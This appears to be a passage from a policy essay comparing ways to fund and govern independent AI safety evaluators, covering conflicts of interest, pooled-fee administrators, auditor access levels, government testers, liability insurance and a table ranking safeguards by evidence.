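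The risk of exposure may not be enough to stop an evaluator from hiding a flaw in a client's safeguards. Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year from each of three developers and finds a flaw in one developer's safeguards. It estimates a 30% chance of losing that client if it reports the flaw, and a 5% chance that the flaw will come to light and lose it all three clients if it doesn't. Reporting has an expected cost of $6 million a year, compared with $3 million for staying silent, so an evaluator that cared only about its income would stay silent. If the developer couldn't choose its evaluator, reporting the flaw wouldn't put that income at risk.

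The bill would also protect licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might take on the work. But losing the license would then be the main threat to a careless evaluator, and an official appointed by the commerce secretary would control the license. Given how quickly the Commerce Department replaced a director of its testing center, political control of licenses is a serious risk. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a more basic concern about whether the bill properly establishes the office meant to run this system.

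None of these texts gives evaluators a right to publish their own findings. Evaluators may not need that right to be honest, since Gujarat's auditors became much more honest while reporting to the regulator and not the public. The right matters more if the regulator might suppress bad news. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that each evaluation should produce a public statement of what the evaluator covered, the overall result and its limits. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to the relevant regulator or court if the company had to fix something. They would also let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records.

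### Four ways to build something better

Kalkar and colleagues want Congress or the states to make AI companies pay into a pooled fund. An administrator independent of the companies and the evaluators would collect the fees and assign the work. Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee would choose among the qualified evaluators by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its skills but couldn't name a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for finding more or fewer problems.

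This design is the closest of the four to what worked in Gujarat, though it relies less on chance and wouldn't pay for accuracy. It would also reserve some money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The main objection is that most of the institutions it needs don't exist, as the paper concedes. There would also be an incentive to capture the administrator, since whoever controlled it could steer every evaluation. And a compulsory fee still leaves the payers some influence if legislators must keep renewing it. Drug companies' fees for government reviews, one of the paper's models, come up for renewal every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry.

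Brundage and colleagues put more emphasis on auditors' access. They want private auditors to examine whole companies, including models used internally and how managers make safety decisions, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do this alone. They define four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's word. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

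Deep access makes it easier for auditors to avoid writing a dishonest report, but it doesn't reduce the financial incentive to write one. Boeing's inspectors, for example, had excellent access to the company. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem. They propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but would let audits begin before a new payment system is in place. That is defensible if the alternative is years without audits, but an industry of auditors paid by developers might then lobby to keep the arrangement.

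Public testers avoid the commercial conflict of interest. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries and recommended that governments take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could handle security audits, checks on management and tests that need only a model's answers. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. If each one cost $250,000 a year, the American center's entire $10 million budget would pay for 40 people.

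Money could solve that problem, but it wouldn't prevent political control. The White House stopped the American center from publishing in June 2026, and with more staff the center would just have had more reports it couldn't publish. A private evaluator funded by a pooled fee could have kept publishing, unless officials controlled its license.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to find out how likely one is and to charge a careless developer more. It would hire evaluators to protect its own money, so a lenient report would hurt the evaluator's client instead of pleasing it. The incentive is attractive because no regulator has to judge whether the evaluator was honest.

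Insurers cap what they will pay, and the harms that worry people most would far exceed any likely cap. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy covers the first $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer bears only $1 million of it, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster is 1% of society's. Insurance should work better for frequent, moderate losses, where insurers can learn from claims. An insurance mandate would achieve little if no insurer offered the coverage. Some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want those requests settled quickly.

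These proposals can be combined. For example, an insurer could use evaluators paid from a pool, and a government institute could repeat a sample of their tests. The table below ranks the individual safeguards roughly by the strength of the evidence for them, not by how well they would work for AI.

| Safeguard | Strength of evidence | Use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fixed fees and repeat checks, combined | Strong: the Gujarat trial, though for physical measurements | None |
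| Outside inspection of evaluators' work | Moderate: part of the Gujarat package, and linked to tougher company audits | FRONTIER Act would allow repeat assessments |
| Payment by someone other than the assessed company | Moderate: the bond-rating study and the Gujarat package | Government institutes and some unpaid evaluators; no law here requires it of private ones |
| Evaluators who aren't the company's employees | Limited: the Boeing case, with no comparison group | Common, though some now work inside developers |
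| Testing by government staff | Limited and mixed: no conflict over fees, but political leaders can suppress results | The American and British institutes |
| Company's duty to publish a redacted report | Limited: US agencies often kept poor records of changes to rules | Illinois from 2028; FRONTIER Act would require it |
| Ban on payment tied to results | Weak alone: the hope of repeat business remains | California, Illinois and OpenAI's own policy |
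| Loss of license for bad work | Untested for AI | California, with procedures due by 2028; FRONTIER Act would require it |
| Evaluator's right to publish | Untested for AI | Depends on individual contracts |
| Mandatory liability insurance | Untested for catastrophic AI risks | None |
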